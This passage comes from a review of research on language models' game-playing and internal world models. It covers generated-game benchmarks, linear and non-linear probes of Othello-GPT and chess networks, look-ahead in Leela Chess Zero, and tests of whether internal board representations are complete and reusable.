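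To test whether the correlation only reflected some models being better at everything, the researchers controlled for LMArena, a general ranking based on people's votes between chatbot answers. The LMArena ranking correlated at 0.72 with the combined results. With it held constant, the correlation between the benchmark and the six games was still 0.90, although with only ten models the interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00.

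This is evidence for a skill that carries over between games. But people vote for style and helpfulness as well as reasoning, so a test of mathematical or logical ability would be a stricter control. All six games also used generated rulebooks, so the shared skill could partly be skill at reading them. Models also differ in ways the overall ranking doesn't show. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, came first in the board game and third in the market, but between sixth and eighth in the card games.

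### Games written by a language model

An experimenter can have a language model invent the games rather than use a generator with fixed parts. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, had o1 write 1,000 rulebooks and the code for each game. They then trained opponents by having programs play against themselves. They filtered out games that had faulty code, never ended or had unbeatable opponents. The remaining 126 games make up gg-bench.

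| Model | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.5% |
| o3-mini | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.5% |
| o1 | 36.3% |

The last three models write out their reasoning before answering, while the first four gave only the number of their move. This is evidence for the reasoning account, but the models also differ in training. All of them date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

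A win rate in gg-bench is harder to interpret than regret. To ensure every game was winnable, Verma and colleagues kept a game only if one version of the trained program beat another in more than 80 per cent of matches, and used the losing version as the opponent. The opponent's strength therefore varies from game to game, and a model could beat it without playing especially well.

A language model may also invent a game that already exists. In one of the games, Isolation, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13. They may not claim a square next to a taken one, and a player who cannot move loses. The first player can always win by taking the middle square and then mirroring every move the opponent makes. Mirroring is a well-known trick, and the game is equivalent to Dawson's chess, a puzzle that mathematicians solved decades ago. The first player's forced win is also a reason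 to have a model play both seats.

### Judging new board games before playing them

The 121 board games in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* are variants of noughts and crosses. They differ in board size, the number of pieces needed in a row, and special rules, such as giving the second player two moves on the first turn. The researchers asked 238 people how likely a draw was and how likely the first player was to win if there was no draw. If *d* and *w* are these two probabilities, and a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the first player's expected payoff is

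(1 − *d*)(2*w* − 1)

A payoff of 0 means the game is fair. One of the games is played on a row of five squares, and three in a row wins. Every winning line includes the middle square. If the first player takes it, the second can take a square next to it and then block the one remaining line. With good play the game is a draw, so its payoff is 0.

In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked newer models the same questions. For 78 of the games, they could compare the judgements with an estimate of the payoff under optimal play. The table gives *R*², the share of the variation in those estimates that the judgements account for.

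| Source of the judgements | *R*² |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct answer | 0.31 |
| GPT-4, written reasoning | 0.38 |
| Simulated random play | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3, written reasoning | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.43 |
| o1 | 0.50 |
| People | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 |
| o3 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 |
| Tree search | 0.89 |

GPT-4's direct answers tracked the optimal payoffs less closely than simulations of random play did. Direct answers from different companies' models were also more similar to one another than to people's answers. Collins and colleagues suggest that the models picked up similar biases from similar training data, which fits the recall account.

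GPT-5's judgements were closer to optimal play than o3's but less like people's. A model that only predicted what people would say should not show this pattern, so the result suggests that GPT-5 worked out its judgements in some way. But DeepSeek-R1's public reasoning contained relatively little simulated play and more often used other methods, including analogies and attempts to calculate the payoff directly. Remembered knowledge can enter the reasoning through an analogy with a known game.

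These tests measure a model's judgements about games, not how well it plays them. A model may correctly predict that a game favours the first player without being able to find the winning moves.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn the rules of unfamiliar environments by interacting with them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best score at its release in March 2026 was 0.50 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day it scored 99.9 per cent on a harness with features for managing the model's context, so scores can depend heavily on the harness.

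The rise in the score is evidence that models have become much better at learning unseen rules. It is evidence of strategic competence only if some of the environments contain an opponent whose choices affect the result, which is worth checking before citing the score for that purpose.

### How far a new game is from known ones

Researchers measure a game's novelty in several ways. Collins and colleagues count the rules that differ from noughts and crosses. For example, a game on a larger board that needs four in a row and allows only diagonal lines differs in three. The count is simple, but one rule change may affect the best strategy far more than three others combined.

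Verma and colleagues used a plagiarism detector to score the similarity of their games' code from 0 to 1. The median similarity between a game and its closest match was 0.41, compared with 0.72 for a set of plagiarised programs. This shows that the games differ from one another, but it doesn't test whether they differ from games in the training data. Similarly, no two of the 360 games in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) have the same possible states, moves and payoffs, but all come from rules on Wikipedia, so language models may have read about every one of them.

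Shadarevian and colleagues measured each game's distance from Kuhn and Leduc poker, two small poker games that researchers often use. If the top models won by recognising poker, their lead should shrink as the games become less like it. Instead, their lead grew with distance, and when the researchers controlled for complexity, distance made almost no difference. But the gaps between models could stay the same even if every model played worse far from poker. Comparing distance with regret on the solved games would show whether play gets worse.

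For a test of recall, the most useful way to measure a new game's distance from a known one is to count the points a player would lose by using the known game's strategy in the new game. An experimenter can program that strategy and run it to find out. By this measure, the distance between Isolation and Dawson's chess is zero, even though Isolation's name and code are new.

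## Looking for the game state inside the network

Good play in a new game doesn't show whether the model tracks the game's state internally. Researchers with access to a network's internal values can look for that state directly and test whether the network uses it to choose a move.

### Activations and probes

As a network processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Othello-GPT, the small network in the best-known experiment, each list has 512 numbers. Researchers can't look up a square's state in a single number, so they train a probe to predict it from the whole list.

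The simplest kind is a linear probe. It gives each possible answer *s* (such as "empty") a score and picks the highest:

score(*s*) = *wₛ* · *x* + *bₛ*

Here *x* is the list of activations, *wₛ* is an equally long list of weights, and *bₛ* is a constant. Researchers can also use the weights to alter the activations, because adding a positive multiple of *wₛ* to *x* raises the score for *s*. A non-linear probe has an extra layer and can combine activations in more complicated ways.

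The full procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on games it did not see in training. Save the activations from each layer, and use ordinary software to work out the true board after each move.
2. Train a probe on some of these games and measure its error on the rest.
3. Train the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network, and another on the raw input.
4. Change the activations along the direction found, so that the probe reports a different board, and let the network finish its computation.
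5. Check whether the network's moves are now the ones that fit the altered board.

The two comparisons in step 3 guard against different mistakes. The probe on an untrained network is needed because even that network passes on some information about its input, so a probe can beat guessing when the network has learned nothing. The probe on the raw input tests Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition that the network computed the representation itself.

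A probe that does clearly better than both comparisons shows that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. The intervention in steps 4 and 5 tests whether it does. If the moves change to ones that fit the altered board, the network's choice depends on the information. If the moves only get worse, the intervention may have damaged the network. A change of the same size in a random direction shows how much damage to expect.

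### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change many squares, but a move list records only the square where the player put the new disc.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network only on such lists, taken from 20 million games of random legal moves. The network had eight layers and, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square a player can move to, with no information about how the squares are arranged. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before.

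To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Still, only 0.02 per cent of its predicted moves were illegal, so it can't have relied on stored games.

They then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. They left out the simpler question of whether a square is occupied, because a linear function can read that directly from the move list. Linear probes had an error of at least 20 per cent, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent for an untrained network. Non-linear probes reached an error of 1.7 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the untrained network. An error of 1.7 per cent is about one wrong square per 64-square board.

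Li and colleagues intervened by changing one square in the network's internal board. They adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output matched the new state, and repeated this in each of the last five layers because later layers would otherwise restore information about the original board. They tested 1,000 positions that can arise in a real game and 1,000 that cannot.

If the altered board had *N* legal moves, they compared these with the network's *N* most probable moves. Each wrong move counts as two errors, one for the illegal move included and one for the legal move left out. With the intervention, the network averaged 0.12 errors on the possible boards and 0.06 on the impossible ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without it. On the possible boards, wrong moves therefore fell from about 134 to 6 per hundred boards. The result for impossible boards is especially strong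 evidence against recall, because no game in the training data could have reached them.

The experiment shows that a network can learn to represent a game's state from move lists alone and use that representation to follow the rules. But this network has no strategic competence, because it learned from random moves and predicts which moves are legal, not which are good.

### Why the coding of the squares matters

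The linear probes had failed, and a non-linear probe can do some computation of its own. A sceptic could therefore argue that the non-linear probe had worked out the board from tangled activations and that the network had no real representation of it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this objection and the finding that answered it.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, but their probes classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player to move. The table gives the best accuracy in any layer.

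| Method | Squares read correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 37.0% |
| Always guess the most common state for that square and turn | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

Simple arithmetic explains the jump from 75.0 to 99.6 per cent. Let *o* be +1 if the disc on a square belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then *o* × *t*. If the network stores *o* and *t* separately, a linear probe can read either one, but getting the colour requires multiplying them, which only a non-linear probe can do. The network had a simple representation of the board, but the first linear probes were trained to predict each disc's colour rather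 than whether it belonged to the player to move. When a linear probe fails, an experimenter should therefore try other ways of coding the state before concluding that the network does not represent it.

The untrained baseline also varies between studies. A linear probe on an untrained network was right 37 per cent of the time here but more than 70 per cent of the time in the earlier study. Guessing the most common state is the harder baseline to beat here, so both are worth reporting.

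The new coding also made the intervention simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" weights to the activations in every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the step-by-step method left. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" weights, which left 0.02 errors.

Some predictions do not seem to depend on the complete board. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes settled on the right set of legal moves in a layer before the whole board became readable. Late in the game most squares are full, so simpler cues may be enough. Yet changing the internal board still worked in these positions, with 0.112 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves. Other tests are needed to decide whether these form one coherent model or a collection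 of separate heuristics.

A successful intervention doesn't prove that the probe has found the network's exact representation. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies networks trained on several variants of Othello. A probe trained on one variant could alter the board in another almost as well as that variant's own probe, even when the two probes' weights were only moderately similar.

### A chess model trained on real games

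The Othello results came from training on random games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) notes that the same linear methods had worked poorly on an Othello network trained on human games. He suspected that about 130,000 human games were too few. Chess has far more recorded games, so he trained two networks on 16 million chess games from Lichess. The networks read each game as PGN text, one character at a time, and were trained only to predict the next character.

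| | 8 layers, 25 million parameters | 16 layers, 50 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Squares read correctly by a linear probe | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Same probe, untrained network | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Players' skill group read correctly | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Same probe, untrained network | 70.2% | 69.3% |
| Moves legal on the altered board, no intervention | 41.0% | 40.5% |
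| Moves legal on the altered board, with intervention | 90.4% | 92.0% |

Karvonen used the "mine" and "yours" coding, with 13 possible states for each square (empty, or one of six kinds of piece on either side). An accuracy of 99.6 per cent means about one wrong square in every four boards. He also checked 100 of the model's games, and by the tenth turn none matched a game in the training data.

He altered the board by finding a piece that the model was about to move and subtracting the weights for that piece on that square from the activations. He left the move list in the prompt unchanged. He did this in 5,000 positions and sampled five moves in each. Without the intervention, only about 41 per cent of the moves were legal on the altered board, mostly because the model kept moving the deleted piece.

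Discouraging the larger model from moving the deleted piece can't fully explain its rise to 92 per cent. If that were the intervention's only effect, the model's other moves would usually be legal on both boards. A better test is to count moves that only the altered board allows, such as moving a queen to the square the deleted pawn used to occupy. After the intervention, 92.0 per cent of the model's moves were legal on the altered board but only 85.4 per cent on the original one, so at least 6.6 per cent were legal only on the altered board. However, the intervention did not affect only the deleted piece. In an example that Karvonen shows, deleting one pawn also made the model's representation of the other pawns less distinct.

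A model can predict a human player's next move more easily if it can estimate how good the player is. Karvonen therefore trained a second probe to tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. Separating these two groups is easier than distinguishing between players of similar strength. Accuracy was 90.5 per cent with the trained network, a clear improvement on the roughly 70 per cent with an untrained one.

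He then averaged the activations from 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average from 2,000 games between weak players, and used the difference as a "skill vector". In normal games against Stockfish's weakest setting, adding this kind of vector raised the larger model's win rate only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent, while subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9 per cent. When games began with 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent.

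Carlini's experiment left open whether absurd moves make a model imitate weak players or lose track of the board. Karvonen's networks recovered much of their strength when he raised only their estimate of skill, which supports the first explanation for these networks. So some of a model's poor play on strange boards can come from imitating weak players rather than from a lack of ability.

A probe may read the board accurately even if the network doesn't rely on that board to choose its moves. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks with 86 million parameters each. They had an opponent choose legal moves that would make the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. If a network relied on the board that the probe reads, these moves should have led it to make illegal replies especially often. In the ordinary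 network trained on 10 million random games, they led to illegal replies in 54 per cent of attempts, compared with 67 per cent for random moves. Random moves also caused illegal replies more often in all the other networks trained on random games.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board states they extracted play no causal role in most of their networks, but their probes read the last layer. In Karvonen's networks, the board was most readable in layer 6 of 8 and layer 12 of 16. By the last layer, a network may already have used it. An experimenter should run the intervention at several depths before deciding that a representation has no effect.

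### Look-ahead in the Leela chess network

A network that represents the current board might choose its move by simple rules of thumb or by looking ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested for look-ahead in the engine Leela Chess Zero. They switched off its external search and studied a single forward pass of the 109-million-parameter network that proposes moves.

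"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solves and a weaker version of it does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If Leela looks ahead, it should represent the rook move before it plays the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to each puzzle, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed puzzle into Leela's run on the original. In layer 10, copying those for the square where the follow-up move would land (h4 in the example) was enough, on average, to cut the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 per cent. Measured in log odds, the effect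 was less than a third as large for the most important unrelated square.

They also found one component that often carries information from the follow-up move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in it to zero was enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. A probe could also read the follow-up move from Leela's activations with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for an untrained copy.

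This is strong evidence for unwritten computation, since Leela produces no text. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that seemed to need look-ahead, so we can infer little about how often Leela uses it in ordinary positions. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela does consider alternatives and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each side's move as one. Both abilities varied greatly with the position.

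Leela can also find the right move internally and then play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the activations from each layer directly to the network's output stage to see which move it would have chosen at that point. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the solution but the final output did not. Leela still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, but its late layers had replaced the solution, often a sacrifice, with a safer move. When they changed the activations to weaken this preference, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. A wrong move is therefore weak evidence that a network did not look ahead.

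### Tests on general language models

Leela is a specialised system that receives the whole board as input. It was trained to match the choices of a search program, which may have encouraged it to look ahead. Jenner and colleagues say their results allow no immediate conclusions about language models.

*A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (Modenbach, 2026) is the most direct recent test of board tracking in general models. Modenbach gave move lists from random legal games to Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B, without fine-tuning either, and trained 737 linear probes on each model. Each probe predicted one yes-or-no fact about the position, such as whether the player to move has a knight on f3. The probes' median accuracy was 96.6 per cent for Qwen and 88.7 per cent for Mistral.

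These figures show that the activations contain much information about the board, but Modenbach did not compare them with results from an untrained network or the raw text. That matters more for chess than for Othello because chess notation states part of the board position. "Nf3" means that a knight has just landed on f3, so a probe could do well by detecting that text and checking for a later move away. He also did not alter the network's internal board to see whether the recommended move changed.

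Accurate probes don't guarantee that the model's written analysis is correct either. Modenbach prints one answer in which the model lists the pieces before recommending a move. The list has White's king on d1, although the king has never left e1.

Other studies train general models on a game first. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Pretraining on ordinary text often slowed learning. After 200,000 random games, LLaMA-2 predicted illegal moves 33.4 per cent of the time if it had been pretrained on ordinary text and 16.9 per cent if it had not. The study shows that these architectures can learn Othello, but gives little reason to think that pretraining on text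 had already given them a useful model of the board.

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three small models on noughts and crosses by rewarding good moves. After training, the best model's activations grouped boards much more strongly by how far the game had progressed, but still grouped them only weakly by strategic situation, such as the need to block a win. A weak pattern doesn't mean the information is missing, and Nagar and Tan conclude that training neither added nor removed such information but changed which features dominate. They also gave the models boards that could never occur in a real game. Probes distinguished these from legal boards perfectly in every layer, but the models still chose ordinary moves.

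The evidence that general models look ahead without writing it out is even weaker. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis by Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Haiku represented a goal in advance and used it to shape the words leading up to it. This planning covered one line of text and did not involve an opponent. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which probes for future words found little in small models and only a modest amount in larger ones.

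*The Weight of Silence* (2026) tests a language model trained to reason about chess in silent steps, which stay inside the network as activations. These steps were almost identical from one board to the next (similarity of about 0.99), and removing or replacing them barely changed how often the model made a legal move. A model given room for unwritten computation therefore may not use it to work on the position. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that changing what a model represents about its opponent also had only weak effects on its moves.

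The results of a successful probe and intervention apply only to the network, kind of input and kind of output tested. Othello-GPT and Karvonen's networks were each trained only on millions of examples of one game, and tracking the board helped with almost every prediction they made. Board games are a tiny part of the training data for a general chatbot, which might get by with cruder cues. Its prompt may also state the position, leaving it nothing to track. Negotiations have no agreed list of facts that make up the state, so an experimenter would first have to decide what to train the probe to detect.

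For chess, at least, researchers could run the whole procedure on an open-weight chatbot. They would give it only a move list, train probes at several layers, and compare them with probes trained on the raw text and on an untrained copy of the model. They would then delete a piece from the model's internal board, have it reply with only a move, and count how often that move is legal only on the altered board.

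## Checking whether the internal model is complete and used for new tasks

Even if a network computes the board from hundreds of unreliable local rules, a probe can find an accurate board inside it, and changing that board can change its moves. Such a network would do well on ordinary games but could fail in an unusual game where several of these local rules give wrong answers at once. It might also be able to use its board only for the task it was trained on. Researchers have therefore examined how Othello-GPT computes its board and developed tests of whether a network behaves as if it had a complete model of the game.

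### Local rules inside Othello-GPT

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* summarises the usual account, in which Othello-GPT first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), co-written by Karvonen, examines how the model carries out each step.

They found that the network appears to update its model of the board with rules like this one: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule sometimes fires when it is wrong, and later layers have to correct the mistake. The network's estimates for individual squares often rose and fell from layer to layer, as they would if the network were adding up many rules that are usually but not always right.

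The second step also looks piecemeal. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, or 15 to 18 for each square. In three of the network's layers, the researchers found single units that together recognised 75 per cent of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off one of these units usually had little effect. In the middle layers, it lowered the probability of the move that unit supports by an average of 1.5 percentage points. Other units respond mainly to the move number, which helps because corners are rarely legal early in a game.

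The researchers' best guess is that Othello-GPT uses a collection of independent heuristics, though they can't rule out that it has also learned a compact algorithm. Commenters on the post questioned whether the two are so different. A short program for checking legal moves also runs as a long series of local checks, and a network that ran them all at once would look like a mass of unrelated rules. Because the finished board for one move appears only in a late layer, the early layers can't use it to work out the board after the next move. Estimates that are usually right may therefore be close to the best an eight-layer network can do.

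Looking at the parts therefore doesn't settle the question. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell suggests asking what a world model should allow a system to do. She accepts that Othello-GPT's internal board affects its moves, but doubts that rules tied to particular squares could easily adapt to a 10×10 board. Experimenters can't run that exact test on Othello-GPT, because it has no tokens for the extra squares. But they can test whether a network treats a position the same way however the game reached it, distinguishes different positions, and can use its internal board for a new task.

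### Different histories, same position

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, treat a game as a finite automaton, which is a list of states with rules for which moves each state allows and where each move leads. They prove that a network has recovered the automaton if it always accepts every legal next move and no illegal ones. But a network that almost always predicts a legal move can still have a very poor model of the game.

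A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. Two players drop discs into two columns, A and B, which hold three discs each. A move is legal if the column isn't full, so the state is the number of discs in each column. Suppose a *permissive* network always accepts a move in either column, while a *streak-counting* network treats a column as full only after three moves in a row there.

| Histories | Continuation | Correct answer | Permissive network | Streak-counting network |
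|---|---|---|---|---|
| AABA and BAAA (same position) | A | Illegal after both | Accepts after both | Accepts after AABA only |
| AB and AA (different positions) | AA | Legal after AB only | Accepts after both | Accepts after AB only |

The *compression* test compares move histories that lead to the same position. AABA and BAAA both leave three discs in column A and one in B, so a network should accept the same continuations after both. The streak-counting network fails this test, but the permissive network passes even though it ignores the board.

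The *distinction* test uses histories that lead to different positions. Both columns are open after AB and after AA, so the same next moves are legal in both positions. The two-move continuation AA distinguishes them, because it is legal after AB but would put a fourth disc in column A after AA. The permissive network fails this test and the streak-counting network passes it, so an experimenter needs both tests. With seven columns of 1,000 rows each, the permissive network would pick a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

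The scores work as follows:

- *Distinction recall* is the share of the shortest separating continuations that the network also accepts after one history and rejects after the other. For AB and AA, there are six that are legal only after AB: AA, ABA, BAA, ABBA, BABA and BBAA.
- *Distinction precision* is the share of the continuations separating the two histories for the network that really do separate the positions.
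- *Compression precision* is the share of same-position pairs for which the test finds no continuation that the network accepts after only one of the histories.

A real network gives every move some probability, so Vafa, Chen and colleagues count a move as accepted if its probability is above 1 per cent. They also sample 30 continuations for each pair, because checking them all would take too long.

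They ran these tests on two Othello networks from the original study by Li, Hopkins and colleagues, one trained on random legal games and the other on championship games. They also added forced detours, sometimes replacing the network's move with another legal one and letting the network continue. The last two columns show how many games stayed legal when each move had a 1 or 10 per cent chance of being replaced with a random legal one.

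| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | 1% detours | 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 66% | 5% |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% |

The network trained on random games passed every test. It made almost no illegal moves even when half of its moves were replaced, or when the software always chose the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability. So even if the network works out the board from local rules, those rules together act as a nearly complete model.

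The championship network's compression score of zero probably makes it look weaker than it is. Human players choose moves for strategic reasons, so a network that imitates them may give a legal but terrible move a probability below 1 per cent, and the test then counts that move as rejected. The earlier moves in a game also give evidence of the players' skill, as Karvonen's skill probe showed for chess. A network that predicts human moves can therefore be more accurate if it makes different predictions for the same position when it was reached through different games.

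Neither excuse applies to the detours, because they test only whether the network's own moves are legal. If a game lasts about 60 moves, a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each move affects only about 45 per cent of games. But 34 per cent of all games became illegal, so roughly three quarters of the games with a detour must have ended in an illegal move. The championship network also had far fewer training games, so this result doesn't show whether strategic play or a lack of data caused the failures.

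The compression score also depends on the length of the continuations checked. Vafa, Chen and colleagues also trained networks on driving directions in Manhattan, where the state is the current intersection and the destination. One network, trained on random routes, scored 100 per cent on compression when the researchers checked only the next turn, but 50 per cent when they checked longer routes.

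They adapted the method to general language models by asking whether a new statement was consistent with earlier clues about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But it scored only 0.56 for distinction recall and 0.21 for compression. The low compression score means that it often judged the same statement differently after two sets of clues with the same meaning. The models tested are old, but an experimenter could repeat the test with a current chatbot because it doesn't require access to a network's activations.

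### Steering a chess network into illegal moves

Random detours may miss the positions in which a network is weakest. Balogh and Jelasity instead tested their 24 chess networks against an opponent that looks for these positions. The opponent plays White and makes only legal moves. On each turn, it tries every legal move and chooses the one after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. The network then plays its most probable move, and the attack succeeds if that move is ever illegal. They started each attack from one of 1,000 ten-move openings in the network's training games.

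For the network trained on 10 million random games, the results were:

| How White chooses its moves | Games with an illegal reply |
|---|---|
| The network's own most probable legal move | 17% |
| The legal move the network considers least likely | 52% |
| A random legal move | 67% |
| The move that makes an illegal reply most likely | 97% |

The second row shows the harsher of the two kinds of detour that Vafa, Chen and colleagues used. In chess, this detour was no more effective than random moves and far less effective than the targeted search. The Othello network's success with detours is therefore less conclusive than it looks, because a targeted opponent might have found gaps that the detours missed.

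A network trained on 16 million human games at first seemed much more reliable, making illegal replies in only about 39 per cent of the targeted attacks. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that its tendency to play good moves kept bringing the game back to familiar positions. When they began the games with random legal moves, the rate rose to 67 per cent after ten moves by each side, 79 per cent after twenty and 86 per cent after thirty. These results agree with the comparisons of familiar and unfamiliar chess positions, but here the network had the full history of the game.

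One illegal move proves, without any probability threshold, that a network doesn't follow the rules perfectly, but it doesn't show how often the network breaks them. A network that chooses a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time would still make an illegal move in about 7 per cent of games with 70 replies, even if the opponent weren't looking for mistakes. An attack is also more likely to succeed the longer the opponent can keep trying, so an experimenter should report how many moves each attack took.

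Many of the networks became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that these networks lack an abstract board that is independent of game length. But networks of this type usually learn a separate signal for each position in the text, and the signals for later positions would have been untrained. A network could therefore fail in longer games even if its method for tracking the board was sound.

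### Fine-tuning on new tasks

A network may follow the rules of a game reliably but be unable to use its internal model of the board for other tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with an *inductive bias probe*. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another. If a network represents Othello games as boards, then when it learns a new task, it should treat move sequences that lead to the same board alike.

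They create each task by giving every board a random label, 0 or 1. Two move lists that lead to the same board always get the same label. They fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples, have it label other move lists, and repeat this for 100 tasks. Since the labels are random, there is no correct answer for a new board. They check only whether the network gives matching labels to move lists that lead to the same board:

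R-IB = P(same prediction | same board)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

R-IB measures whether the network gives the same labels to inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether it gives different labels to inputs with different states. A network that labels everything 1 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. Two different boards get the same random label half of the time, so Vafa, Chang and colleagues rescale the scores to make 1 ideal and 0 uninformative. All the move lists in the Othello test contain the same moves in different orders, so a network can't score well just by recognising which moves occurred.

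The researchers tested five types of network. In the table, "new" networks learned the labelling tasks from scratch, and "trained" networks had first learned to predict Othello moves.

| Network | Legal moves | R-IB, new | R-IB, trained | D-IB, new | D-IB, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 99.2% | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 99.6% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
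| Mamba | 99.9% | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 99.9% | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

All five models almost always predicted legal moves but scored much lower on the new tasks. Learning Othello made every model except the transformer more consistent about the same board, but all five became worse at telling boards apart.

The networks seemed to group boards by their legal moves. The trained transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. When Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructed board often had some wrong squares but still implied the correct legal moves.

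In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain why this might happen. Training can push a network to represent a square because the square affects the next legal move, because it will affect a later one, or because the network uses the same weights at other points in the game where the square does matter. A square that doesn't affect the next move lacks the most direct of these pressures. Rofin and colleagues estimated the combined pressure over the course of training at 12 to 19 units for squares that affect the next move and 4 to 10 for those that don't. Probes were also less accurate on the second group. An average accuracy across all 64 squares can hide this difference, so an experimenter should report the two groups separately.

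However, the inductive bias scores depend heavily on the amount of fine-tuning, not only on the network. When Vafa, Chang and colleagues increased the number of labelled examples from 10 to 500, the trained transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85. With few examples, the transformer gave most boards the same label, and with many it distinguished even between move lists that led to the same board.

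Random labels are also an unusual task because they have no pattern to learn. On three tasks that did have a pattern, learning Othello first clearly helped the transformer. Its accuracy rose from 75 to 96 per cent at judging which colour had more discs on the board, from 86 to 97 per cent at judging whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half, and from 97 to nearly 100 per cent on a similar question about the edges. These gains are hard to explain if the network had learned nothing reusable about the board.

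Even a network with a perfect internal board might have a low D-IB. Two boards that differ by one disc have similar representations, so a simple function learned from 100 examples will often give both the same label. Running the same fine-tuning on a network that receives the true board as input would show how much of the shortfall comes from this effect.

### The Othello re-examination

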